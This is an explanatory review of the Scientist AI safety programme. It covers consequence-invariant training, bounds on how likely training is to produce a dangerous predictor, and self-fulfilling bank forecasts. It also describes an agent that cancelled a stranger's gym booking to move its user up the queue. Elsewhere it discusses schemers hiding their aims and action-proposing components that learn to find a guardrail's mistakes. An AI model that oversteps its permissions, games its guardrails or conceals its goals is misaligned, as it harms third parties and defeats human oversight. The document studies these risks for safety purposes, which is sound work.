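In a variation, the marker moves around a circle, like the hand of a clock, from a random starting position chosen after the predictor's release. Shuffles can now rotate the whole circle, so the predictor must make the same forecast at every position. The predictor could keep the marker drifting clockwise but couldn't make it settle at three o'clock. This version doesn't require assuming that all published forecasts are equally likely beforehand, because the shuffle changes only the random starting position.

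### What the symmetry does not protect

Bengio and colleagues point out that the mirror symmetry does not protect position 0. Exchanging left and right leaves 0 where it is, so a predictor that announces 3/4 to the left of 0 and 1/4 to the right satisfies the equation, yet it would hold the marker near 0.

The equation also allows a predictor to steer towards +10 from the right half of the line and towards −10 from the left half. It would not be biased towards either target, but it would make the marker much more likely to end up near one of them, which matters if reaching either is the harmful event. In general, the protection is stronger when shuffles can exchange an outcome for many separate alternatives, all of which the predictor can describe. Bengio and colleagues call this "a critical caveat that we do not analyze".

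The guarantee also depends on the prior. Suppose the prior in the first random walk made it certain that the predictor would steer towards +10. Exchanging left and right would then turn a certain event into an impossible one, so the exchange would no longer be a valid shuffle, and the steering would not violate the definition. Bengio and colleagues argue that any definition that the posterior always satisfies must have this weakness. They therefore require a broad prior that does not favour particular outcomes, and their argument does not cover deliberate manipulation of the prior or the data.

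The property is hard to check by asking a trained predictor questions. To prove a violation, a tester would have to find a valid shuffle that moves the relevant events, which in a realistic model of the world could mean changing thousands of connected statements. Exact symmetry may also be too much to expect of a network that processes text. It might learn faster about "right" than about "left" because the words appear in different contexts. Bengio and colleagues accept that the requirement is strong and may need relaxing, but believe developers could design an objective that meets it by construction. Part of the design would be to ask about an event and its shuffled counterpart equally often in training.

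Finally, the plain ban may not be equivalent to the formal definition. The argument about +10 and −10 suggests that a typical reward for consequences breaks the symmetry, but the paper presents it informally, not as a theorem. Nobody has shown that obeying the ban is enough to satisfy the definition, and Bengio and colleagues have not analysed whether the stop-gradient objective satisfies it. A developer who used that objective could therefore say that training contained no explicit reward for influence, but could not yet claim that the symmetry holds.

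### Labelling text by its source

Even without rewards for consequences, a predictor can still pick up goals from human text, such as the scientists' emails asking for more computing time. Scientist AI is meant to avoid this through contextualization, Bengio and colleagues' term for labeling every item in the dataset before training.

Direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven statements count as facts. Almost everything else becomes a record of what a source said and when. "I need more computing time" would become "On 3 May, a physicist wrote to the computing centre: 'I need more computing time'". The predictor has to estimate whether such statements are true and explain them, for instance by the size of the physicist's project. It does not have to continue the email as the physicist would.

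The truth of a claim is a separate, unobserved variable. When a source makes a claim, training must include the claim's truth among the possible reasons the source made it. Fornasiere and colleagues illustrate the difference with the example of an internet full of claims that the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model would become more likely to repeat the claim. A predictor with labelled data would learn more about the people who make it, and could still infer from measurements that the claim is false.

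Labelling does not remove the predictor's knowledge of how people pursue goals, which it needs to forecast what they will do. Bengio and colleagues argue that developers could in principle recover ordinary next-word predictions from the predictor. Someone could therefore ask it what a determined person would do next and carry out the answer. The hope is only that the predictor will not treat those goals as its own when asked a factual question.

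This depends on the predictor distinguishing facts from reports in subjects where almost all of its data are reports. Bengio and colleagues expect that true claims will often be the simplest explanation for what many independent sources say, but they treat this as an assumption to test. They specify what the labelling must achieve but do not provide a finished algorithm for it.

### What LawZero has built and tested

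Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*. The design has changed considerably since the February 2025 proposal. The original version had a world model, which would generate possible explanations of the data, and an inference machine, which would learn to answer questions partly from examples the world model generated. In the March 2026 overview, these became a generator, which produces hypotheses and arguments, and an estimator, which estimates how probable they are. Only the estimator has to be neutral. The July paper keeps this division but calls the two parts the Explainer and the Predictor.

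Some of the mathematical methods already exist. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* cites work in which neural networks learned to sample explanations roughly in proportion to their posterior weight. When the paper was written, researchers had tried this only on short theories about particular subjects, with networks much smaller than the leading AI models, and had not shown that it would work at a larger scale.

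The 2025 plan also included a quicker project to adapt an existing language model to estimate the risks of another system's actions. The full predictor would not start from such a model, because ordinary training on human text has already taught it to imitate people. Bengio and colleagues suggest that adapting one with labelled data and their objective could still show whether the adapted model is safer or reasons more accurately than the original.

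Neither the March overview nor the July paper reports results from a trained predictor. Fornasiere and colleagues described the work as under way, with tests of each component at increasing scales. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the July paper, describes the paper as a formal argument that rests on assumptions, with proposed experiments to test them. In one experiment, researchers would ask the predictor pairs of questions that differ only in whether they concern a fact or somebody's claim about it. Others would check whether its answers stay the same when the wording or language changes, and whether it treats contradictory statements as true.

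LawZero (2026) announced on 27 July that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate core components of Scientist AI at scale. In November, Be Giant still described the system as one researchers were building. The evidence for consequence-invariant training therefore consists of small worked examples and proofs about an ideal target.

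## Whether dangerous predictors are rare enough for training to miss them

Consequence-invariant training removes the rewards for influencing the world, but a predictor could still become dangerous by accident. Gradient descent starts from random parameters and passes through many imperfect predictors, one of which might underestimate risks in just the way that lets a harmful plan succeed. Bengio had earlier listed such errors as an open problem in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*. Bengio and colleagues address this problem in the July 2026 paper on Scientist AI with an upper limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor.

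### What counts as dangerous

The designers name a harmful event, H, such as the system escaping human oversight. The scaffold uses the predictor as a guardrail by having it estimate the probability of H if an answer is published and if nothing is. The scaffold withholds the answer if publishing it would raise the estimated log-odds of H by at least a set threshold. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), and doubling a small probability adds about 0.7 to them.

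A predictor that underestimates harm can therefore cause the guardrail to allow its own answers. To judge the outcome independently of the predictor, Bengio and colleagues use the Bayesian posterior that training is meant to approximate. They call a predictor dangerous if, according to this posterior, publishing everything the guardrail allows, rather than nothing, raises the log-odds of H by more than a limit the designers choose.

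Suppose H has a posterior probability of 1% if the system publishes nothing and 3% if it publishes whatever the guardrail allows. The log-odds then increase by 1.12, from −4.60 to −3.48. The predictor is dangerous if the limit on this increase is 1, but not if it is 2.

This definition doesn't depend on motive, so a predictor with a hidden goal and one with an accidental blind spot are equally dangerous if they cause the same harm. It leaves out any harm that the posterior doesn't predict.

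### The bound

Dangerous predictors could be rare overall but common among accurate ones. Suppose a developer creates a million random networks. Of these, 999,000 have a high loss, and one of them is dangerous. The other 1,000 have a low loss, and 100 of them are dangerous. About one network in 10,000 is dangerous overall, but training moves networks towards a low loss, and one in ten low-loss networks is dangerous.

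Bengio and colleagues therefore divide the range of possible losses into narrow intervals of equal width. A loss band is the set of all predictors whose loss falls in one interval. The loss here measures disagreement with the posterior, so predictors in the same band are about equally inaccurate, though they may be wrong about different things. The bound uses two numbers:

- R, the initial share, is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the parameters are random.
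- C, the enrichment factor, is the most by which training multiplies the dangerous fraction of any band, at any step.

The probability that the predictor is dangerous at training step t is an average over the bands:

P(dangerous) = sum over bands b of P(dangerous | b) × P(b).

Within each band, the dangerous fraction is at most C times its initial value, and that initial value is at most R. Each term is therefore at most C × R × P(b). The band probabilities add up to 1, so

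P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

If R is one in a million and C is 50, the probability is at most one in 20,000. The bound still holds if training moves predictors between bands, because R is already the value for the worst band.

Bengio and colleagues describe the theorem as "algebraic" given an assumed bound on enrichment, C. Formally, they assume only that C is finite, which isn't enough to make the result useful. Suppose one in a million predictors in a band is dangerous at the start, and training makes all of them dangerous. C is then a finite number, one million, but the theorem's bound is 1. The safety argument works only if R is very small and C is far below 1/R, and the theorem doesn't establish either condition.

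### Ten thousand coordinated errors

The argument for a small R is that serious harm usually requires many errors that fit together. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a predictor acts as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and H is severe harm to many initially healthy users. For H to occur, the chatbot would have to influence each user gradually, and the guardrail would have to approve one harmful reply after another.

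Suppose this takes 100 errors for each of 100 users, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of the predictors in a band make any particular error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all of them is

0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, had made the same point with the board game Go. If one move in 100 is good and a player needs about 100 good moves to win, a random player has a 10⁻²⁰⁰ chance of winning. Bengio proposes measuring agency by the logarithm of this probability, meaning the number of binary digits needed to pick out the successful behaviour. The Go example gives 664 digits, and the chatbot example gives about 66,000. On this view, the harder a goal is to achieve, the less likely a predictor is to achieve it by accident.

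Bengio and colleagues describe the 1% as illustrative and say that their theorem does not assume independence. R is the actual fraction of predictors that make the whole pattern of errors, for whatever reason, so we can infer very little about R from the figure of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ unless the errors are close to independent.

### One cause for all the errors

A neural network uses the same parameters for all 10,000 estimates, so its errors are likely to be related. Suppose an internal feature makes the network treat a chatbot's words as having no effect on a user's health. This one mistake would make all 10,000 estimates wrong, because the network would give the same probability of harm whether or not the chatbot sends its reply. The difference in log-odds would be zero, so the guardrail would approve every reply.

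If one predictor in a million has this feature, the dangerous fraction is

10⁻⁶ + (1 − 10⁻⁶) × 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁻⁶.

The answer would be the same for a million users. Picking out one predictor in a million takes only about 20 bits, compared with 66,000 for the separate errors.

Measuring how often predictors make each error would hardly reveal whether a few of them have the feature. Any particular error occurs in 1% of predictors if none has the feature and in 1.000099% if one in a million has it, yet the chance that a predictor makes all 10,000 errors is 10¹⁹⁹⁹⁴ times as large in the second case. One in a million might still be an acceptable risk, but training could increase it. If training made the feature up to 1,000 times as common (an enrichment factor of 1,000), the upper bound on the risk would be one in 1,000. Nobody has measured how common such features are in a predictor of this kind.

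### Correlated errors in the appendix

An appendix to the paper replaces the independence calculation with a geometric one. It treats a predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with d dimensions, roughly one for each question. In the simplest case, all the arrows in a band have the same length and every direction is equally likely. Suppose m of the dimensions matter for the harm, and a predictor is dangerous only if they account for at least a fraction v of the arrow's squared length. The average fraction is m/d. If v is larger than this, the chance of reaching it is at most

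exp(−dD/2), where D = v ln(vd/m) + (1 − v) ln((1 − v)/(1 − m/d)).

With a million dimensions, of which 10,000 matter, the average is 1%, and the chance of reaching 2% is below 10⁻⁸⁴⁹. With 100 dimensions, of which one matters, the average is again 1% and D is unchanged, but the formula's upper bound on that chance is 82%. The protection depends on how many ways errors can vary independently. A feature that shifts 10,000 answers together reduces that number, no matter how many questions there are.

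Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this problem, warning that the exponent "can collapse" if harmful errors line up with flat directions, which are changes to a predictor that barely affect its loss. Predictors with the same loss can differ greatly along a flat direction. If the chatbot error lay along one, many predictors in a band might make that error.

The main proposed safeguard is to give a guardrail's questions a minimum weight in training, so that errors on them raise the loss. Suppose these questions have 1% of the weight, and the harmful feature adds 0.25 to the squared error on each of them. The overall loss then rises by 0.0025, so gradient descent favors removing the feature. But if the feature affects only questions about gradual emotional influence, and these are one in 1,000 of the guardrail's questions, the loss rises by only 0.0000025. The training questions therefore have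 to cover the specific kind of harm, which is difficult if nobody has thought of it.

The appendix's full bound on the dangerous fraction of a band is

exp(K + K₀ + ln N − dΨ).

Here dΨ is the geometric exponent, which equals dD/2 in the simplest case, and N is the number of different error patterns that could cause the harm. K₀ measures how much the real starting distribution favours dangerous predictors compared with a neutral one, and K measures how much training then favours them.

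Bengio and colleagues expect K and ln N to grow at most in proportion to m, but that could still be too much. In the million-dimension example, m is 10,000 and dΨ is only 1,957, so either term could cancel the protection. If harmful errors had to make up half of the squared length instead of 2%, dΨ would be about 807,000, and the protection would probably hold. It isn't known which case is closer to a real predictor.

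### How much training can raise the share

Training always favours some predictors over others with the same loss. Suppose networks learn faster if they judge each chatbot reply separately, without considering the earlier conversation. Such networks might then be more common among trained networks than among random networks with the same loss. They would miss harm that builds up gradually over a conversation, even though training never rewarded them for missing it.

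Bengio and colleagues expect C to be small because the training objective contains no signal about which predictors would cause harm, so the gradients could lead towards dangerous predictors only by coincidence. This is a good reason not to expect training to select predictors for being harmful. But the fast-learning networks are an example of such a coincidence, and Bengio and colleagues accept that consequence-invariance does not rule it out.

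Another difficulty is that the fractions R and C describe random networks that happen to have a loss as low as a trained network's. Almost no random network can forecast the weather, so such networks would practically never occur. The theorem requires only that their probability be above zero, but a developer would have to estimate what fraction of them is dangerous.

A similar dispute concerns whether training is likely to produce "schemers", AIs that conceal their aims while they plan to gain power. Some researchers have argued that it is, because more possible goals lead to scheming than to honest behaviour. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* rates such "counting arguments" as "~0 evidence" and quotes a rebuttal by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope.

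The argument that dangerous predictors are rare also relies on counting, although it reaches the opposite conclusion. Counting alone is a poor guide to what training finds. For example, there are far more ways to fit a set of training examples and fail on new ones than to succeed on both, yet trained networks often succeed on both. The theorem accounts for this with C, but only studying the training process could show how large C is.

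### A scheming agent inside the best explanation

So far, the danger has come from predictors that depart from the posterior. The posterior itself might also be dangerous, because some of the explanations it combines contain agents with plans.

Cohen and Hutter examine an extreme version of this worry, which Paul Christiano proposed in 2016 as possibly correct. In one possible explanation of a predictor's data, intelligent beings outside the observed world broadcast everything the predictor observes, in case it is simulating them. After reproducing its observations correctly for a long time, they insert a well-timed mistake. The predictor repeats the mistake, which leads people to build an AI that serves the beings. Intelligent beings pursuing their interests are simple to describe, so a prior that favours short explanations might give this explanation significant weight.

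Cohen and Hutter reply that the complete explanation is not short. The beings would have to choose at random among worlds worth influencing and happen to reproduce human behaviour on Earth. A rival explanation is that the data come directly from a random world worth influencing, without the beings. Both explanations have to specify the world and where in it the data come from, so that part is equally long in both. The first also has to describe the beings and their scheme. If this took 30 more binary digits, a prior that halves the weight for each digit would make the first explanation about a billion times less likely than the second.

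Cohen and Hutter add that if the beings made the explanation simpler, people ought to believe the same thing about their own experience. This makes the scenario look unlikely, but nobody can calculate how long the two explanations are. They also report that in later conversations with Christiano they struggled to clarify the point about where the data come from.

Bengio and colleagues consider a more ordinary case, in which the evidence suggests that a hidden malicious actor is at work. An honest posterior would include this possibility, and the guardrail would become more cautious as a result. Suppose the posterior gives a 1% chance to an explanation under which publishing an answer leads to harm 90% of the time. Otherwise the chance of harm is 0.1%, and it is also 0.1% if the scaffold publishes nothing. The overall chance of harm after publishing is

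0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 1%.

The log-odds rise by about 2.3, so a guardrail with a threshold of 1 would withhold the answer. The Explainer, another part of Scientist AI, proposes explanations for the data, and people could also discover the suspected actor by reading them.

That works if the explanation openly predicts the harm. But the beings in Christiano's scenario would give a reassuring answer exactly where a mistake mattered. If their explanation had most of the weight, the posterior would underestimate the harm. The bound would not help, because the posterior's own probabilities determine which predictors count as dangerous. Bengio and colleagues say that their guarantee is relative to the posterior. Protection against this scenario therefore requires an argument like Cohen and Hutter's, that such explanations are too complicated to get much weight.

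### Knowledge that the predictor does not express

A network's internal state could contain information that is missing from its answers. In the chatbot example, the network might internally represent a reply as harmful but still report a low probability of harm. AI safety researchers call the problem of extracting this information "eliciting latent knowledge".

In the 2025 talk, Bengio offered a partial solution. Developers sort the predictor's answers into true, false and unknown, depending on whether the probability it assigns is close to 1, close to 0 or in between. With enough data and computation, the predictor's confident answers become reliable, although it may still answer "unknown" to questions it could work out. A developer can allow for this by treating "unknown" as a reason not to act.

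Whether a reply will cause harm is usually uncertain, so Bengio replaces that question with one that has a definite answer. For example, a developer can ask whether the posterior probability of harm is between 90% and 95%, which is either true or false even if nobody can tell whether the harm will happen.

The guarantee describes what happens as data and computation increase, and it covers only typical questions. A predictor with finite training could still be confidently wrong in rare cases, including the ones where a guardrail matters most.

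The July paper adds a check on the predictor's reasoning. If the Explainer's reasons do not support the conclusion, the probabilities that the predictor gives to the reasons and the conclusion are inconsistent, and the loss rises. Bengio and colleagues accept that some internal representations may have no equivalent in words. In principle, a goal-pursuing process could use these representations to give coherent explanations while distorting the answers that matter for safety. They reply that this would need a pattern of coordinated errors, so the argument again depends on R and C.

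When an audience member asked which part of the programme might prove hardest, Bengio mentioned that the meanings of statements could drift during training. For instance, "This reply is safe" might come to mean "the user will not complain". Bengio thought this should not happen but could not completely rule it out, and suggested testing whether the predictor uses language as an ordinary language model does.

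Bengio and colleagues argue that drift is dangerous only if it systematically favours the harmful event, and that such drift should be rare. But if the meaning of "safe" changes, so does every answer that depends on the word, which is another way for one cause to produce thousands of errors.

### A weaker result in the limit

Bengio and colleagues also offer a simpler result for readers who doubt that C is small. With enough computation, the predictor approaches the posterior, so its guardrail should approach the one an exact posterior would provide. If that ideal guardrail keeps the total risk within the level the designers set, the trained system will too, in the limit of unlimited training.

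This argument does not depend on how rare dangerous predictors are. But a developer can't use it to decide when it is safe to stop training, and every developer has to stop at some point.

It also assumes that the ideal guardrail keeps the risk of harm low enough over a whole deployment, which a limit on each answer does not guarantee. Suppose the guardrail allows any answer that raises the log-odds of harm by less than 0.01, and the system publishes 1,000 answers that each raise them by almost that much. If the increases add up, the log-odds rise by nearly 10, which would take a 0.1% probability of harm to about 96%. One solution is to cap the total increase and divide it among the answers. A cap of 1 would allow each of the 1,000 answers an increase of 0.001. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice of method to future work.

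### Testing the assumptions

In an article for general readers, LawZero says that its training "does not produce a schemer", which is a stronger claim than the theorem proves. LawZero also says there that the assumptions would benefit from "empirical stress-testing", and the July paper suggests how to do some of this testing.

Researchers could train many predictors from different random starting points, group them by loss, and search each group for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, while finding none would only limit how common they could be. If they tested 3,000 independently trained predictors and found no dangerous ones, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 is dangerous, assuming their tests would recognise a dangerous predictor. They would need about three million predictors to support a figure of one in a million, and no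 practical number of tests could support 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

Such tests measure how common dangerous predictors are after training, but they don't separate R from C. To estimate R, researchers would need a sample of random networks with low loss. Bengio and colleagues suggest adapting methods from statistical physics that estimate how many states a system has at each energy level. They also suggest adding noise to gradient descent so that it explores many networks with similar losses.

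Researchers could look for a large C by comparing predictors with the same loss and checking whether anything that training responds to, such as gradient size, correlates with underestimating a chosen harm. If so, training might favour the dangerous predictors by accident. Bengio and colleagues think that adding noise during training might reduce this effect, but nobody has tested it.

Researchers could also look directly for errors with a shared cause. If two errors each occur in 1% of predictors and are independent, they should occur together in one predictor in 10,000. If they occur together in one in 200, they probably have a common cause. A few thousand small networks would be enough to detect a difference this large, but not to detect a feature that only one network in a million has.

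There appears to be no published reply to the bound yet. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an earlier critique of the wider programme, objected that the consequences of success have not been thought through. According to Be Giant, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, and Scientist AI will first be used as a guardrail for other companies' AI models. In that role, as in the chatbot example, a single blind spot could lead it to approve the same kind of harmful action every time.

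## Where influence can return when the predictor is used and retrained

Influence can return even if a developer has trained a predictor without rewarding influence and the predictor has no hidden goal. It can return through any of three decisions people still have to make: which forecasts to publish, what data to train the next version on, and whether to let software act on the answers.

### Two accurate forecasts for one bank

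Every week a regulator picks one of many similar banks and publishes a forecast of the chance that it will fail. If the forecast is below 0.5, depositors stay calm and the bank fails with probability 0.05. Otherwise they rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails with probability 0.95.

The forecasts 0.05 and 0.95 are both self-consistent, and both have an expected squared error of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. In the earlier bank example the harmful forecast had the lower loss, but here the two are equally accurate in expectation. Whoever chooses between them decides whether the bank is likely to survive, even if the choice is just a default setting in a program.

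Scientist AI's predictor answers a separate question about each forecast that could be published, so it does not have to choose which one to publish. A separate program, the scaffold, makes that choice.

### Why the harmful forecast looks like a success

If the regulator always published 0.95, 95% of the banks would fail, and anyone who checked the forecasts against the records would find them perfectly calibrated. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, call such cases "errors without error signals".

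Their main example concerns police captains who receive daily forecasts of where crime will be high. A software bug has made the forecasts random, but nobody knows this. One captain sends extra officers to the predicted areas, where they record more crime than they otherwise would have. The forecasts therefore seem right, and this captain has no reason to look for a fault. A second captain only changes which officers patrol those areas, and a third sends officers away from them. These two captains see that the forecasts don't match the records and can start looking for the fault.

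Similarly, doctors who forecast a poor outcome for a patient in a coma may withdraw life support, and the patient's death then fits the forecast even if the patient could have recovered.

A controlled trial can supply the missing error signal. The regulator could withhold its forecasts in randomly chosen weeks. If 30% of the banks with unpublished forecasts failed, compared with 95% of the others, publishing the forecasts must be causing failures. But King and Mertens point out that people often need forecasts before anyone can run such a trial.

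### Rules for choosing a forecast

Oesterheld and colleagues suggest using self-consistent forecasts only where exactly one exists and it is desirable. That would exclude this bank. It would also exclude a bank in their own paper, where the chance of a run after a forecast of p is

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

so that forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% all come true. The table shows what four other rules would publish for each bank, assuming a 30% chance of failure if nobody publishes a forecast.

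| Rule | Bank with two self-consistent forecasts | Bank with three |
|---|---|---|
| Commit least about the future | a tie between 5% and 95% | 60% |
| Prefer the less harmful forecast | 5% | 10% |
| Publish nothing | no forecast | no forecast |
| Report a range fixed by a formula | 5% to 30% | 10% to 30% |

Fornasiere and colleagues mention the first rule as a way to choose without regard to consequences. They do not define it, but the natural reading is to publish the forecast nearest 50%. This does not determine which forecast to publish for the first bank. For the second, it selects a forecast that makes a run six times as likely as a forecast of 10% would. Ignoring consequences keeps the system from favouring an outcome, but people still bear the consequences of the forecast it picks.

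Bengio and colleagues allow the scaffold to prefer the less harmful forecast if it follows explicit criteria that people have audited. This is clearly better for depositors, but it deliberately steers the outcome, and its success depends on the quality of the list of harms and of the predictor's estimates of them. Most people would agree that a bank failure is bad, but they might disagree about which of two self-consistent election forecasts is less harmful.

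Sometimes no forecast is self-consistent. Suppose the government rescues a bank if the forecast probability of failure is 50% or more, and the bank then fails only 5% of the time. With a lower forecast there is no rescue, and the bank fails 95% of the time. Bengio and colleagues would have the scaffold publish the forecast that comes closest to being correct. A forecast of 50% misses by 45 percentage points, and one of 49.9% misses by 45.1. The two are almost equally inaccurate, but only the first leads to a rescue, so the scaffold faces much the same choice as before.

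Publishing nothing leaves the bank with a 30% chance of failure, which is worse than publishing 5%.

### Reporting a set instead of a number

The last rule in the table comes from *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026). Heitzig accepts that forecasts will influence people, since people ask for forecasts to act on them, but worries that a capable system could learn to exploit any freedom to pick among self-consistent forecasts. Heitzig therefore proposes reporting a set of probabilities that a formula determines completely.

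Let f(C) be the probability of failure after the regulator announces the set C, and let f(∅) be the probability after no announcement. The answer is the smallest set C that satisfies

C = {f(C′) : C′ is any subset of C, including the empty one}.

The answer is a set of possible outcomes, and a reader may narrow it down and act on any part of it. The equation requires the set to contain exactly the outcomes that can then happen. A theorem about ordered sets guarantees that the equation has a smallest solution.

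For the first bank, the calculation starts with the 30% chance of failure when there is no forecast. Announcing 30% would keep depositors calm and lead to a 5% chance, so 5% is added to the set. Announcing 5%, or both numbers together, would again lead to 5%, which is already in the set, so the calculation stops. For simple probabilities, Heitzig would report the whole interval, here 5% to 30%.

This removes the choice, but the answer then depends on what would happen without a forecast. If 60% of banks failed when nobody published anything, the same steps would give 60% to 95%, and publishing that range would start a run. Heitzig acknowledges that the smallest set can leave out some self-consistent forecasts and describes a variant that includes them all. For this bank, it would include both 5% and 95%. That describes the danger fairly, but depositors might well withdraw their money after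 reading it.

The formula also relies on the predictor's estimate of how people would react to each possible set of probabilities. Regulators rarely publish such sets, so the predictor would have little data for these estimates, and an error in them could change the answer just as a bad choice could.

### The guardrail compares an answer with silence

The forecast the scaffold picks must still pass Scientist AI's guardrail, which compares the log-odds of harm if the forecast is published with the log-odds if nothing is published.

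Suppose the harmful event is the bank's failure, and the threshold for withholding a forecast is an increase of 1 in the log-odds of failure. If the bank has a 30% chance of failing if no forecast is published, publishing 0.95 raises the log-odds from −0.85 to 2.94, an increase of 3.79, so the guardrail withholds that forecast. Publishing 0.05 lowers the log-odds, so the guardrail releases it.

Now suppose depositors expect a weekly forecast and take a missing one as bad news, so that silence also leads to a 95% chance of failure. Publishing 0.95 no longer increases the log-odds of failure compared with withholding it, so the guardrail releases the forecast. Bengio and colleagues state that they assume withholding is the cautious option, and that cases where silence is risky need a separate analysis.

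The guardrail could even create such a case. If it withholds only alarming forecasts, depositors who know this can infer that a missing forecast was alarming. Withholding some harmless forecasts at random would make a missing forecast less informative, but people would then go without those harmless forecasts.

### Three rounds of retraining

A predictor's answers can also affect the data that developers use to train its successors. Bengio and colleagues allow the dataset for the next training run to include observations of what the published answers led to, labelled in the same way as any other record.

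Suppose the first dataset comes from years when nobody published forecasts and 30% of banks failed. The regulator retrains an ordinary predictor on the latest records after each round:

1. The first predictor publishes 30%. Depositors stay calm, and 5% of banks fail.
2. The second predictor trains on those results and publishes 5%. Again 5% of banks fail.
3. The third predictor trains on the same failure rate and also publishes 5%.

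The first predictor changed the second one's data and made that data easier to predict. No training run rewarded the first predictor for this, because its training ended before the new data existed. Bengio and colleagues likewise argue that the current training run cannot reward any attempt to manipulate future data.

The result can be harmful even without an incentive to influence the data. If the first dataset had come from a financial crisis in which 60% of banks failed, the first predictor's published forecast would have been 60%, which would have set off runs. The second and third forecasts would have been 95%, and 95% of banks would have kept failing. This outcome would have resulted from the years the archive happened to cover, and training would not have favoured it over the other one.

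### When retraining does create an incentive

Suppose the regulator starts with the calmer archive and has two versions of the first predictor. Version A publishes 30%, and version B, because of an error in training, publishes 95%. The regulator tries each version on different banks.

| Version | Loss on the archive | Share of banks that fail after its forecasts | Loss in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, publishes 30% | 0.21 | 5% | 0.11 |
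| B, publishes 95% | 0.63 | 95% | 0.05 |

A regulator who chooses between the versions by testing them on the archive keeps version A, but one who chooses by how well they did in use keeps version B, because B causes the failures it predicts. Choosing by performance in use is the same as the outer loop in the earlier experiments, with whole training runs in place of training steps.

The mistake can persist after the regulator replaces the procedure that caused it. After a round with version B, 95% of the banks in the newest records have failed. On those records, a forecast of 95% has a loss of 0.05 and a forecast of 5% has a loss of 0.86. A regulator who now switched to choosing only by recorded data, and used only the newest records, would still publish 95%. Keeping the older records helps, especially if each one includes the forecast people had seen.

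Bengio and colleagues' ban on choosing versions this way applies only to the developer's training process, but other people choose between predictors too. If several companies sell bank forecasts, customers will tend to move to the one with the best public record, which will then have more money to train its next version. A company may also drop a design after a bad year. These choices reward accuracy that comes from influence, though the signal would be weak because they are slow and involve few comparisons.

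King and Mertens distinguish two kinds of feedback loop, which fit these two cases. In an "outcome feedback loop", the results of earlier forecasts become data for later ones, as in the three rounds of retraining. This can spread a predictor's influence without rewarding the predictor for it. In a "credibility feedback loop", people trust a source more because its forecasts came true, so they rely on it more. This comes closer to a reward, because people use the most successful source more, however it achieved its success.

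### Searching, experimenting and requesting compute

A more useful system might search the web, run experiments or request extra computing power before answering. Scientist AI's predictor is not supposed to seek any of these. According to Fornasiere and colleagues, if two theories fit the past equally well, the predictor averages their forecasts rather than looking for an experiment to decide between them.

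For example, one theory might give a bank a 20% chance of failing after a certain rumour, and the other a 60% chance. The predictor predicts 40%. Finding out which theory is right would reduce its expected squared error by 0.2² = 0.04, but the quickest way to find out might be to spread the rumour.

Bengio and colleagues assign any tool use to the scaffold, whose code people can inspect. The scaffold may call a tool only if doing so reduces the error in approximating the posterior for the current question. The predictor receives the result as background information, labelled by source as usual, and training must not reward the predictor for influencing the world through tool calls. If a trained component chooses which tools to call, a call should count as successful when it improves the training objective, J, not when it has some effect on the world.

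Read strictly, this would give no credit for spreading the rumour, because J measures how far the predictor is from the posterior for a given set of facts, and an experiment changes the facts. Extra computing power does improve J, because it brings the predictor closer to the posterior for the same facts. A component trained to improve J could therefore learn to request as much computing power as it could get. Some researchers expect predictors in general to seek resources like this, but here the behaviour would arise in a part of the system that the ban on rewarding consequences was not designed to cover. The developer can at least see where the requests come from and write a fixed budget into the code.

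### Building an agent on a predictor

Companies mostly want AI systems that act, and Bengio no longer presents Scientist AI as an alternative to such systems. In an interview on 16 April 2026 for the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said that LawZero's next step after the guardrail would be an agent with "the same kind of safety guarantees". The agent would use the predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal and a safety goal, then choose what to do based on those estimates.

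Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe a scaffold that proposes to install a software patch. The predictor estimates the chances that the patch will repair a security flaw, interrupt an essential service or introduce another flaw. The goal and the limit on the chance of an interruption are part of the scaffold, not the predictor. Suppose one patch has a 90% chance of making the repair and a 4% chance of interrupting the service, while another has chances of 80% and 0.5%. If the limit is 1%, the scaffold installs the second patch.

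Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the main difficulty is over-optimisation. If developers train the part that proposes actions separately from the guardrail, that part may learn to find the guardrail's mistakes, much as people find prompts that get round a chatbot's safety training. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful action in 1,000. It would stop nearly every harmful action that came up by chance, but an agent that searched through 10,000 harmful actions would find about ten that the guardrail approves.

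Bengio proposes, in part, that the predictor estimate how reliable each of its answers is, so that the guardrail can reject an action when the answer is unreliable. If this caught 99% of the wrong approvals, a search through 10,000 harmful actions would succeed about one time in ten, but a search through a million would still find about ten that the guardrail wrongly approves. The estimates mean a dangerous search must try more actions to succeed, but they can't make it safe unless something also limits the search or stops training from rewarding it.

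Bengio said in April that the mathematics behind the predictor's guarantees could be extended to a modified way of training the agent. The July paper does not include this extension and leaves the safety of agents built on the predictor to future work, so keeping the guarantees in an agent is still a research aim. The paper also warns that training the predictor itself on the results of its actions would bring back the pressure that the design is meant to exclude.

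Lu and Bengio describe a real case in which an Australian man asked an AI agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and tested this by removing the person at the front of the queue. The man moved from fourth place to third, and the agent could not undo the cancellation. An agent built on an accurate predictor might do the same if its list of harms left out other people's bookings, because the action served the user's goal. Lu and Bengio therefore want software separate from the predictor to check permissions and targets before any important action, with a person deciding in doubtful cases.

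### When a chess classifier becomes a chess player

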